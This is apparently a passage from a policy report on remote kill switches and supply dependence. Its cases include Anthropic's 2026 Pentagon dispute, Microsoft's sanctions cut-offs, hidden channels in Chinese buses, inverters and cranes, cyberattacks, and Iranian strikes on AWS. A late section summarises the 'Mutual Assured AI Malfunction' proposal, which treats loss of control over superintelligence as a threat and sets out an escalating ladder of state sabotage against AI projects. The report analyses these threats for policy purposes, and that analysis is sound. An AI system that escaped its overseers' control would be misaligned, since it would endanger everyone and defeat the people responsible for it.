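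The terms of use, which started the dispute, gave Anthropic the least practical control. The company could not detect or prevent a breach, so it could only sue or refuse the next contract. If the model had run on Anthropic's own servers, the company could have enforced the same clause far more effectively by suspending the account.

The Pentagon still depended on Claude. Several civilian agencies blocked it within hours of Trump's post, but the Pentagon gave its own departments up to 180 days to remove it. Hegseth announced that Anthropic would keep providing the service for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the changeover. The threat would have been unnecessary if the Pentagon could have replaced Claude overnight.

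### The threat to compel supply

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth had also warned that the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the two restrictions. The 1950 act lets the president direct private companies to meet defence needs. Lin found this threat hard to reconcile with the designation, since using the act would have meant treating the company as essential to national security. Hegseth went ahead with the designation and did not use the act.

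An order under the act could have removed the restrictions in the contract, but changing what the model learned in training would have been harder, because someone at Anthropic would have had to train a new version. As in Hart and Moore's theory of debt, the state would have needed skill that it could not seize. An engineer retraining a model under protest can do it slowly or badly, and officials may not be able to tell.

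Anthropic's conduct in 2026 shows how much the legal form of a government demand matters. It refused the Pentagon's contract terms, lost business and sued. When the Commerce Department sent it a letter, however, it complied the same evening, although it thought the letter was wrong.

### Sanctions and ownership rules

Before 2026, the best-known withdrawals of cloud services involved Microsoft and international sanctions.

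In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft said that it had never stopped or suspended services to the court, but acknowledged the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official from its services and said it had been in contact with the court throughout. The two accounts differ over whether Microsoft cut off the court or only Khan, and in its statement Microsoft did not say who had closed the account. That October the court confirmed that it would replace its Microsoft office software with openDesk, an open-source package from Germany.

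The Russian company Rosneft owns 49 per cent of Nayara Energy, which runs one of India's largest oil refineries. The European Union put Nayara under sanctions on 18 July 2025. A few days later Microsoft suspended its services to the company, and employees lost their email and the Teams messaging system. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, saying that it had paid for its licences and that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the services on 30 July, about a week after suspending them.

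Europe had thus disrupted Nayara through an American supplier, although it had no authority over the company in India. The refinery kept running because its pumps did not depend on email. Its output fell, mainly because shipowners and buyers grew wary of its products, as Iran's customers had at Abadan. If Microsoft had also run the software that controls the refinery, the suspension could have shut the refinery down.

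Anthropic has also cut off customers without a government order. In September 2025 it barred companies more than 50 per cent owned by firms from countries where it does not sell, such as China, wherever those companies operate. It cited national security, and an executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A provider may therefore withdraw a service voluntarily, even at a financial loss. The June directive affected all users because it depended on each user's nationality and took effect at once, whereas this rule depended on ownership, which a company can investigate over weeks.

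As with Starshield in Ukraine, paying the bills did not protect the customers in either the Nayara case or the June one.

### Open weights as an outside option

A developer can't disable an open-weight model that an operator runs on its own computers, but the model is a useful alternative only if it is capable enough and the operator can afford to run it. Kimi K3 was the most capable open-weight model when Moonshot announced it in July 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint assessment in which the British and American governments' AI testing institutes compared Kimi K3's ability to break into computers with that of the best closed models.

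| Test | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaws, out of 41, that it exploited to run any code it chose | 0 | About 20 |
| Average progress through a simulated 32-step network attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers do not get that version, so the practical difference is smaller for them. Hacking is also a demanding test, and Woodward and Rogoyski point out that much defensive work, such as sorting security logs and reviewing code, does not need the most advanced model. A warehouse that uses a model to sort orders or direct robots may lose very little by switching to an open one.

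Hardware is a bigger obstacle. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, so storing the model takes 15 AI chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a cluster of 100,000 chips at $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 a chip. At that rate, 64 chips cost between $1.9 million and $3.2 million, before electricity and staff. An operator outside the United States may also need to satisfy American chip export rules.

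Suppose a firm loses $200,000 for every day without its AI model. A 19-day withdrawal, like the one in June, would cost it $3.8 million. An open model that can do 70 per cent of the work would save about $2.7 million. If the hardware to run it costs $2.4 million and lasts four years, the firm pays $600,000 a year, which is worthwhile only if the chance of such a withdrawal is above about 23 per cent a year. For a firm that would lose ten times as much each day, the same hardware is worthwhile if the chance is above about 2 per cent. Large companies and governments therefore have a good reason to own a fallback, while a smaller firm would do better with a smaller open model, or with hardware that it also uses for everyday work.

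A contract with a second provider costs much less. It would have been enough in June, when the order covered only two models, but it would not protect against an order covering every American provider. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two suppliers, preferably in different countries, plus an open-weight model that the operator regularly practises switching to. A withdrawal like the one in June would then limit the operator's work but not stop it. The two also note that the American government gave its own security agencies similar advice in a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

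The supply of open models also depends on governments. Most of the strongest are Chinese, and China could stop its companies from publishing the next generation. In July 2026 the United States was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. An association writing on behalf of 179 technology founders and companies asked officials not to restrict publication itself, and a coalition that included Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied on the opposite side.

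Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that an operator should keep its own copy of the weights and enough hardware to run them, rather than count on downloading or renting the model in an emergency. A stored model loses its value slowly as it ages, so its owner has time to look for a better one.

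## Inspections and disclosures of remote access

There is no public record of anyone stopping a Norwegian bus or a Taiwanese chipmaking machine from abroad. Inspectors, makers and officials have nevertheless reported that someone could, and governments have restricted imports and remote access partly because of such reports. The capabilities they describe differ in how much they reveal about the maker:

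- An ordinary update channel lets the maker read diagnostics and replace software. The maker may never have meant it for disabling, but whoever can install new software can usually install software that stops the machine.
- A documented disabling function exists to stop the machine, and the maker tells buyers about it.
- A hidden function or channel is one that the maker, or someone else in the supply chain, has concealed from the buyer.

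### Two buses inside a mountain

In 2025 Ruter, which according to Fortune (2025) runs half of Norway's public transport, put two electric buses inside a mountain to isolate them from outside networks. One was a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong, the other a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that neither bus's cameras were connected to the internet. The VDL bus could not receive updates over the air. According to ScandAsia, a technician has to plug into it to change its software.

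The Yutong bus receives updates over the mobile network through a Romanian SIM card, and the same connection reaches the control system for its battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus. Experts also found weaknesses in an update platform that Yutong and other companies use. A hacker might have been able to exploit them before the platform's provider fixed them.

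Ruter examined only one of the roughly 850 Yutong buses that EVMagz counts in Norway. Testing one bus is enough to reveal a feature that Yutong designs into the model, but not a device added only to particular vehicles. The test also compared a new bus with an older one, so it provides little evidence of whether Chinese and European makers differ.

The remedy was fairly simple because the bus's critical systems had only one connection to the outside. Ruter is adding a way to cut that connection and a way to delay incoming signals so that staff can examine an update before it reaches the bus. Ruter expects later models to be harder to isolate because driver assistance will link more of their systems.

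Nahverkehrspraxis' *Norway stages European ‘Cyberbus-Gate’* reports that the results, published on 28 October, prompted responses in Denmark and Britain. The Danish transport company Movia, which had 262 Yutong buses, began looking for ways to close the loophole. Denmark's civil protection agency told Movia that it knew of no case of anyone deactivating an electric bus. The British government opened its own inquiry. Cursor's *Kill switches*, an article from Eindhoven University of Technology, reports that the operator Transdev in the Netherlands began examining its buses and said it had agreed with Yutong that "such systems are not permitted". Yutong said it used vehicle data only for maintenance and improvement.

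### Radios in inverters and modems on cranes

In May 2025 Reuters' *Rogue communication devices found in Chinese solar power inverters* cited two unnamed people who said that unexplained communication equipment had been found inside some inverters and that American energy officials were reassessing the risk. One of them said that batteries from several Chinese suppliers had also contained undocumented devices, including cellular radios. Power companies usually put a firewall between an inverter and its maker, but a radio inside the case could bypass it.

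Reuters could not determine how many devices anyone had examined, and it did not name the makers, so no company had a specific finding to answer. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters* (2025), called the Reuters article "short on fact and long on innuendo". There may be an innocent explanation, such as a maker using one circuit board in several models and listing the radio only for some of them. China's embassy in Washington accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security and smearing China's achievements.

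Later accounts exaggerated both stories. Cursor states that kill switches were found in Yutong's buses, although Ruter had found an update channel. It also quotes a professor who described the Reuters article as about a "massive number of kill switches" in power converters. Deye blocked its own inverters in 2024, apparently without needing a hidden radio, which is better evidence that a maker can disable such equipment.

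DW reports no known case of anyone using Chinese-made inverters to shut down part of a European grid. It quotes Christoph Podewils, who heads a lobby for European solar manufacturers, as saying that control of about 10 gigawatts would be enough to cause major disruption. That is the output of a million home systems of 10 kilowatts each.

The evidence on port cranes is more detailed. In 2024 two committees of the US House of Representatives published a Republican-led study of cranes made by the Chinese company ZPMC, after reviewing contracts and questioning the company. WTTL reports that the committees had learned of cellular modems on crane components at one port and another in a server room at a second port, beside the cranes' firewall and network equipment. The ports had not asked for the modems, and the contracts did not mention them.

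The committees called the modems a "significant backdoor security vulnerability", according to The Record, but also said the modems were intended to collect data on equipment use. ZPMC denied responsibility for installing them. The Watch's *Congressional panels find risk with PRC-linked cranes in U.S. ports* quotes the study's statement that the installer's identity, "while likely ZPMC, remains unclear". Many contracts let other companies send components to ZPMC for installation, so several firms had handled the equipment before delivery. The American Association of Port Authorities said it knew of no security breach caused by the cranes.

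### Switches that makers have disclosed

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the smallest transistors on chips and cost more than €200 million each. Their biggest buyer is the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, in an article republished by TechCentral, that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could disable the machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, ASML and TSMC declined to comment, and the article cites no inspection.

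The sources described the shutoff as part of ASML's regular servicing and updates, so it may be an update channel that could also be used to disable the machines. They also said the machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had already told CNN that an invasion would make the company's factories "non-operable" because they constantly depend on foreign materials, parts and software.

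A remote switch would therefore mainly deny an invader the short time the machines would keep working, and only if the command could reach them in wartime. Officials may have revealed the switch to deter an invasion, but China's claim to Taiwan does not depend on the chip factories.

Makers of machine tools, the computer-controlled machines that cut metal parts, are more open about their locks. IndustryWeek's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility, Export Compliance* (2007) reported that the Japanese company Yamazaki Mazak was fitting "relocation detectors" to all its new machines to prevent resale to buyers barred by American and Japanese export laws. If an owner moves the machine, it will not run again until Mazak supplies a code, according to American Machinist's *Mazak Makes a Stand on Export Control Compliance*.

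DMG MORI's *Export Control* describes a stricter procedure at another large maker:

1. An export-control employee registers the GPS position where the machine will stand and the name of the colleague who will visit.
2. The colleague takes a second GPS reading on site.
3. The company activates the machine only if the two readings match.

*For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024), a notice from the Japanese makers' trade association JMTBA, tells owners to consult the supplier about moving a machine, even to evacuate it from a disaster or at their government's request. A state that takes away a locked machine therefore needs the maker's help to use it.

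A state that seizes the whole factory can avoid triggering the lock by leaving the machines where they are. StateWatch reports that Ukrainian intelligence identified 1,400 Western machine tools at 160 Russian weapons plants, and that about 80 per cent had probably arrived before the full-scale invasion. DMG Mori had made more of them than any other company. Some of the machines may have had no lock, since DMG Mori (2024) said that August that it was still expanding the installation of such devices. The company had lost control of its factory in Ulyanovsk in February 2024. According to StateWatch, the factory resumed production for Russia's defence industry the same year.

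### A fighter jet that may not need a switch

In March 2025 the United States suspended military aid and intelligence to Ukraine, and European newspapers asked whether it could also disable the F-35 fighters it had sold to allies. Belgium's chief of defence said he had "no indication that this is possible". Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the American office that runs the programme said, "There is no kill switch". Nvidia has similarly denied that its AI chips have one. Such statements are weak evidence, because a supplier with a secret switch would probably deny it too. But nobody has produced evidence that the F-35 has one.

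TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* argues that the United States could get much the same result as a kill switch by withdrawing support. Before a mission, crews load the aircraft with data files on enemy air defences, which help it plot a route where radar is least likely to detect it. American facilities prepare these files for most customers, who are not allowed to run independent tests outside the continental United States. Without new files the jet can still fly, but it becomes easier to find and shoot down. Many of its electronic units are sealed, and customers must send them to designated facilities for repair.

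A customer cut off from the F-35 supply chain would probably be affected quickly, because parts are already short and it would have few other sources. According to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the share of time that American F-35s could perform at least one of their missions fell from 67 per cent in 2021 to 44 per cent in 2025, partly because of a lack of spare parts. Russian airlines could buy parts for their Western jets through intermediaries, but TWZ thinks smuggling F-35 parts would be extremely difficult, if not impossible.

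In 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying Russian air defence missiles and withheld aircraft that Turkey had paid for. Israel is the only operator with a deal to run its jets outside the American logistics network, install its own software and do its own heavy maintenance, but it still needs parts from abroad.

### What an inspection can prove

| Equipment | Who looked or spoke | What they examined | What the evidence supports |
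|---|---|---|---|
| Yutong bus | Ruter | One bus | An update channel that could stop the bus |
| Chinese inverters | Two unnamed people | Unknown number | A possible hidden channel |
| ZPMC cranes | Two House committees | Contracts, and finds at two ports | Undocumented modems, with the installer disputed |
| ASML machines | Unnamed people | No reported inspection | A probable remote shutoff |
| Japanese machine tools | The makers | Their own products | A documented disabling function |
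| F-35 | Governments and the manufacturer | No published inspection | Dependence on data and parts, with no evidence of a switch |

An inspector can prove that a remote channel exists by finding a modem and tracing its connections, but can seldom tell from the hardware what the manufacturer meant to do with it. The Eindhoven researcher Savio Sciancalepore told Cursor that a manufacturer can use the same access to repair a fault quickly or to tell the device to disable itself. Software can provide more evidence of intent, as when Dragon Sector reported finding the coordinates of rival workshops in Polish trains, which are hard to explain as maintenance.

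Proving that a machine has no hidden switch is nearly impossible. Modern chips have billions of components, and Cursor's experts know of no test that can detect subtle hidden behaviour in them. A secret code could activate the switch, or a built-in clock could do so on a certain date. If the code is a 64-bit number, an inspector trying a million numbers a second would need about 585,000 years to try them all.

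Inspectors can also miss a device that is present in only some units. If someone has hidden a radio in 1 per cent of a maker's inverters, an inspector who opens 100 at random has a 37 per cent chance of finding none. The inspector would have to open about 300 to reduce that chance to 5 per cent. Even a perfect inspection cannot rule out a disabling function that the maker adds in a later update. Ruter therefore wants to examine each update before it reaches the bus.

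### Restrictions on access and imports

In November 2024, Lithuania's parliament passed a law that stops companies from countries Lithuania considers a threat, including China, from remotely controlling solar, wind and storage plants above 100 kilowatts. According to pv magazine (2024), the law applied to new plants from 1 May 2025 and to existing ones a year later. LRT (2024) reports that Lithuania had more than 1,000 solar and wind farms of this size, and that operators could keep Chinese equipment if they added safeguards.

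The law does not cover smaller rooftop systems, although a million of them could add up to the 10 gigawatts that Podewils warned about. It is meant to prevent foreign companies from switching plants off, but it also gives domestic grid operators a new reason to disconnect them. Operators can now do so if a plant does not comply, according to *Lithuania's grid operators can now disconnect solar plants without cybersecurity measures* (2026).

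The European Commission has gone further by targeting the equipment itself. *Impacts of the EU inverter ban* (2026) reports that it is restricting EU funding for solar projects that use Chinese-made inverters. Avoiding these inverters would also protect against hidden radios in them, which could bypass the safeguards Lithuania requires. But the evidence for such radios is much weaker than the evidence for update channels, and replacing equipment costs more than blocking access to it.

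The industry association SolarPower Europe complained that the funding ban was unclear and caused "deep uncertainty" (Norman, *SolarPower Europe*, 2026). In September the Commission rejected calls for a delay (Euronews, *EU rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters*, 2026). The consultancy Wood Mackenzie forecasts that the restrictions could cut new solar and storage installations in central and eastern Europe by at least 5 per cent through 2030 (Energy Global, *Wood Mackenzie*).

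A ban based on country of origin can also be criticized as discriminatory, because it treats every Chinese maker alike, whatever an inspection of its products finds. *EU inverter restrictions could shift from countries to individual high-risk suppliers* (2026) describes a draft that would partly address this criticism by judging suppliers individually. *EU expert group urges curbs on high-risk solar suppliers* (2026) reports that in October an expert group advised the Commission to restrict high-risk suppliers in every part of the solar market, including small plug-in systems. EU officials were still discussing the restrictions in late November.

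The United States put a 25 per cent tariff on Chinese port cranes in 2024 and promised more than $20 billion for ports, partly to bring crane production back to the country. The Chinese company ZPMC had made about 80 per cent of the ship-to-shore cranes in American ports, and port authorities objected that no American company made an alternative. In October 2025 the Trump administration announced a further 100 per cent tariff, then suspended it for a year under a trade truce with China. The suspension suggests the tariff was at least partly a bargaining tool.

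A US Commerce Department rule adopted in January 2025 bans Chinese and Russian connectivity software from new cars starting with model year 2027, and connectivity hardware starting with model year 2030. The rule applies only to passenger vehicles weighing less than 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), so it does not cover city buses like the one Ruter tested.

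## Disablement by attackers, enemy states and faulty updates

A vendor that can stop its customers' machines over a network has to keep attackers out of that network and avoid stopping the machines by mistake. Since 2022 attackers have disabled satellite modems across Europe and equipment at Polish power sites, and a security company has crashed millions of its customers' computers with one faulty file. Iran used drones to stop Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, so it didn't need network access.

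### Satellite modems and wind turbines

On 24 February 2022, as Russian troops invaded Ukraine, an attacker broke into the network that managed broadband modems for the KA-SAT satellite. Using commands the modems were built to accept, the attacker erased data they needed to connect. Large numbers went offline within about 45 minutes. According to *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) by Viasat, which owned the satellite, the attack affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. A subsidiary of Eutelsat, Viasat's former partner, still operated the part of the network that was attacked, under a transitional agreement.

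The attack did not damage the satellite or the modems' electronics, and the network was stable again within days. But the affected modems could no longer connect, and many could not receive a repair over the air. A factory reset would have fixed them, but Viasat found it quicker to send out new ones and shipped nearly 30,000 in the first five weeks.

The satellite outage cut off the German manufacturer Enercon's remote monitoring and control of 5,800 wind turbines in central Europe, with a total capacity of 11 gigawatts, according to Euronews' *Satellite outage knocks out thousands of Enercon's wind turbines* (2022). The turbines kept generating in automatic mode, and grid operators could still limit their output. Enercon needed nearly eight weeks to reconnect more than 95 per cent of them, according to evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online*. Many of the wind farms had no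 backup link, so Enercon relied on their owners to report faults until they were reconnected.

Enercon could no longer see the turbines' state or give them instructions, which are two of the four abilities that make up effective control. The turbines did not need Enercon's permission to run. If they had needed regular authorisation over the satellite link, as Deye's inverters apparently do over the internet, the same attack might have stopped them. Their combined capacity was slightly more than 10 gigawatts, the amount a European solar lobbyist thought would be enough to cause major disruption, although wind turbines seldom all run at full power.

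### The attack on Polish power and heating

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers struck more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), from the country's computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction. The attackers wrecked the controllers that grid operators used to supervise the wind and solar farms, but the farms kept producing electricity. At the heating plant, security software blocked the destructive program.

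In August 2026 CERT Polska disclosed another attack from December 2025, on a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. The attackers did stop a steam turbine and the water treatment system there, but the operators reacted quickly, so the outage was short and the residents kept their heat, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026). Investigators worked for more than three months and traced the intrusion partly to a network configuration that many other Polish organisations also used.

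The attackers also had enough access to the wind and solar farms to interrupt generation. CERT Polska estimates that losing all 30 would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. A larger attack of the same kind might, because the sites used similar equipment and companies in the industry often reuse passwords across sites.

### A faulty security update

CrowdStrike sells software that protects large organisations' computers from attack. On 19 July 2024 it sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1%* (Doan and Day, 2024), a Bloomberg article, reports Microsoft's estimate that this was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. But many of these machines belonged to organisations that other people depend on. TechTarget reported that the outage halted airline services and disrupted healthcare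 organisations and government agencies, with effects lasting into the following week.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Many of the crashed computers could not stay on long enough to download the fix, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. A significant number were working again within a few days, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike update snafu affected 8.5 million Windows devices*. CrowdStrike said 97 per cent were working again by 25 July.

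In the Viasat and CrowdStrike cases, damage done in minutes took days or weeks to repair because it also broke the connection that the company would normally have used to fix it. A vendor that plans to pressure a customer by temporarily disabling its machines runs the same risk if the command leaves them unable to receive further commands.

### Scattered and shared failure

Suppose a country has 10,000 automated plants, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of stopping in any year. About 100 will stop in a typical year, and the number will nearly always be between 70 and 130. Now suppose the plants never stop by themselves but share one remote switch, with a 1 per cent chance of being misused to stop them all in any year. The expected number of stoppages is still 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 a year, but on average no plants stop in 99 years out of 100 and all 10,000 stop in the other.

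If the plants failed independently, the probability of all 10,000 stopping in the same year would be 1 in 10^20,000. With the shared switch, the chance of at least one total stoppage in 30 years is 26 per cent. Recovery from a total stoppage would also be much slower. A repair service that can restart ten plants a day easily handles two stoppages a week, but would need nearly three years to restart all 10,000.

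The country could instead buy its plants from ten vendors, each with its own switch for 1,000 plants.

| Arrangement | Expected stoppages a year | Yearly chance that 1,000 or more plants stop | Yearly chance that all 10,000 stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 100 | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| Ten independent switches | 100 | 9.6% | 1 in 10^20 |
| One shared switch | 100 | 1% | 1% |

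With ten vendors, large stoppages become more frequent, but each usually leaves nine-tenths of the plants working, and these can cover some of the lost output. This assumes that the ten switches are independent. If all the vendors rely on one cloud company, a fault there could stop every plant. If the chance of such a fault is 0.1 per cent a year, the yearly chance of a total stoppage rises from practically zero to about that level.

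The calculation also treats misuse as equally likely at any time, but attackers choose when to act. The Viasat attack came at the start of an invasion and the Polish one in freezing weather. Attackers are therefore most likely to disable several plants at once when people most need them and repair crews are already busy.

### Safeguards and their cost in speed

A vendor can make a wrongful shutdown less likely by requiring two people to approve it. If an attacker has a 1 per cent chance each year of stealing each person's credentials, and the two thefts are independent, the chance of stealing both is 0.01 per cent. But a genuine emergency stop must also wait for both people. If each answers in time 95 per cent of the time, both do so only about 90 per cent of the time. Letting any two of three people approve the command raises that to about 99 per cent, while the attacker's chance rises to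 only about 0.03 per cent.

The machines must check the approvals. If only the vendor's office software checks them, an attacker who reaches the management network, as in the Viasat case, can send commands directly to the machines. Extra approvals also do little against a government order, because everyone who must approve works for the company that received it.

A delay of 24 hours between a command and its effect would give owners time to notice and cancel it, but it would also make the switch useless against a machine that is about to hurt someone. The vendor could let a command to stop one plant take effect immediately and delay any command that would stop more than 100. The 100-plant limit would have to apply to the day's total, or an attacker could send 10,000 single-plant commands.

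A local override lets people at the site keep a plant running, or restart it, whatever commands the vendor's servers send. This may take minutes if trained staff are present, as at the smaller Polish heating plant, but at an unstaffed solar farm a technician has to drive there first. Anyone who holds the site can also use the override, including soldiers who have seized it or an operator defying a lawful order to stop. Owners should therefore want an override if they mainly fear the vendor, but may be safer without one if they mainly fear seizure.

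Releasing updates in stages limits the damage from mistakes. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1 per cent of the affected computers and waited an hour, it would probably have crashed about 85,000 of them instead of 8.5 million. The rest would have waited at least an hour longer for protection, and attackers can use that time when an update helps computers recognise new malicious software. CrowdStrike nevertheless adopted staged releases for such files after the outage. Staging would not catch a malicious update designed to do nothing until a certain date.

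### Strikes on data centres in the Gulf

None of these safeguards protects a data centre from physical attack. On 1 March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, considers this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The strikes disrupted about 60 of Amazon's cloud services, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. Kahn (2026) reports that the outages affected banking and payments.

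AWS divides each region into "availability zones", separate sites meant not to fail together. This protects against fires and power cuts, but an enemy can attack several zones at once. The March strikes took two of the three UAE zones offline. In April AWS lost a second zone in Bahrain, and with it the whole region. Iran struck there again on 21 July. Its Revolutionary Guards said they had used cruise missiles against Amazon's central data infrastructure, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). They had reason to exaggerate, but Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a republished CNN report, says satellite images show extensive damage.

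Some customers lost data permanently. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, reports that in September AWS stopped trying to recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. AWS was still trying to restore the other two UAE zones and promised further news about Bahrain in early 2027. Most customers had already moved to other regions, using backups or copying data they could still reach. The strikes disabled the Bahrain site for far longer than any of the cyberattacks disabled their targets, but did much less harm to customers who kept a copy of their data in another country.

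Iran said it attacked Amazon for supporting the American military (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Amazon has a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, and a single data centre can hold both military and commercial data. Early in the war, Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a list of 29 technology sites in the region that they planned to strike, including some owned by Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The United States attacked a data centre in Iran in response. By early August the two countries had attacked at least five data centres between them, Egypt Independent reports.

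The strikes gave Iran less bargaining power than a remote switch gives a vendor, because Iran could only offer not to strike again.

### Deterrence by threatening to sabotage AI projects

A year before the Gulf strikes, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argued that the ease of disabling data centres could keep the peace between great powers. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that a state that built superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could either lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and gain the power to dominate its rivals. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and a state that expected this would have little reason to race ahead.

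The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They believe it already describes relations between the leading AI powers, because sabotage is so much easier than defence. A state could respond to a threatening project with increasing force:

1. spying on the developers and their sites
2. secretly spoiling the training of a model
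3. openly attacking a data centre or its power supply by computer
4. attacking either of them physically
5. threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI

The Gulf strikes support the claim that data centres are hard to defend. They do not show whether the threat of attack would deter anyone from building superintelligence, because Iran was already at war and was not trying to prevent that.

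The threat works only if a state can tell when a rival's project has become dangerous. Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold has called this the proposal's "observability problem". A better algorithm could bring a breakthrough without visible construction, and a false alarm could start a conflict.

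False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 AI projects are dangerous, and a state's spies correctly identify 90 per cent of the dangerous ones but wrongly accuse 5 per cent of the others. They would report 18 dangerous projects and 49 harmless ones, so nearly three-quarters of their accusations would be wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues partly anticipate this problem, arguing that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, so states need not rely on spies alone. AI systems might carry out the inspections and report only whether a site was breaking the rules, though Hendrycks and colleagues call this idea speculative.

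An attacker that sabotages a rival's model training must decide whether to reveal its responsibility. Secrecy is safer for the attacker, because training is so unpredictable that the developers may blame an ordinary fault. But developers who do not know that a rival sabotaged them will simply try again. If the attacker makes its responsibility clear, it invites retaliation. The Polish case shows how uncertain attribution can remain even after a long investigation. CERT Polska linked the attack to a group associated with Russia's FSB security service, while two security companies suggested a group from Russian military intelligence, according to the security vendor Rescana's *CERT Polska Report*. Because both suspected groups are linked to Russia, a government may know enough to decide how to respond, but it would not if the suspects belonged to different countries.

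Hendrycks and colleagues answer that deterrence needs only a general understanding that rivals are ready to sabotage dangerous projects. A developer that expects interference has a reason to hold back even if it could not prove who was responsible. That is plausible while a project is being planned. Once a state has spent billions on it, an unexplained training failure seems more likely to make the state tighten security than abandon the project.

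A state might instead try to protect its data centres by building them underground. Hendrycks and colleagues think this would take three to five times as long as normal construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The site would be hard to cool and expand, and rivals could sabotage it during construction or recruit someone inside. They recommend that states formally agree not to fortify their data centres, because a state that felt safe from sabotage could race ahead. The Gulf strikes may push governments to fortify them anyway. By September 2026 the UAE was considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

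Spreading the work over many sites is cheaper than burying it, but protects some kinds of work better than others. Training a large model still usually requires thousands of closely connected chips, so an attack on one site can delay it by months. A finished model is much easier to protect, because even one as large as Kimi K3 fits on a single disk drive, and work can resume elsewhere from a copy, as AWS's customers in the Gulf showed. Sabotage is therefore a more credible way to stop a state from building a dangerous model than to deprive it of one it already has.

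Whether a state would carry out its threat depends on how its rival would respond. Suppose a state would lose 100 if a rival's project succeeded, and it gives the project a 10 per cent chance of success. A strike that halves this chance would reduce the state's expected loss by 5 (100 × 0.1 × 0.5). The state would strike only if it expected to lose less than 5 from retaliation, which is unlikely if the rival has nuclear weapons. If the project's chance of success rises to 80 per cent, the same strike would reduce the expected loss by 40, but by then there may be little time left, and a copy of the model may already be somewhere the strike can't reach.

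Mutual assured destruction avoids part of this problem because it threatens retaliation for a nuclear attack, which is hard to mistake. Under MAIM, a state would have to attack first, in response to progress it can only partly see. Hendrycks and colleagues would reduce the danger by having states state in advance which actions they would take at each stage. They would also build data centres far from cities and rely on cyberattacks, since they think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. A cyberattack on a training run would provoke less retaliation than a missile, so the threat to use one is more credible, but it would probably delay the project less.

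They also suggest joint off-switches that would let several states stop a project together. If the states had to agree first, using the switch would be less likely to start a war than an attack by one of them. But a switch that covered all the world's large data centres would be a shared point of failure, and anyone who gained control of it could stop them all at once.

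## Designs and rules for limiting AI chips from a distance

A joint off-switch like the one Hendrycks and colleagues suggest needs equipment that responds to it. Many proposals put the control in AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models. Some would only check where a chip is, while others would slow it down or stop it. By late 2026 Nvidia, the leading designer of these chips, had deployed location checks on part of its fleet, but most of the stronger controls were still only proposals.

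### Why chips are the proposed point of control

Developers cannot train or run a leading model without the most advanced chips, and very few companies can make them. TSMC made more than 90 per cent of these chips as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, and TSMC depends on ASML for its machines. Each chip is a physical object with a serial number, so a regulator can count chips in a way that nobody can count copies of a model.

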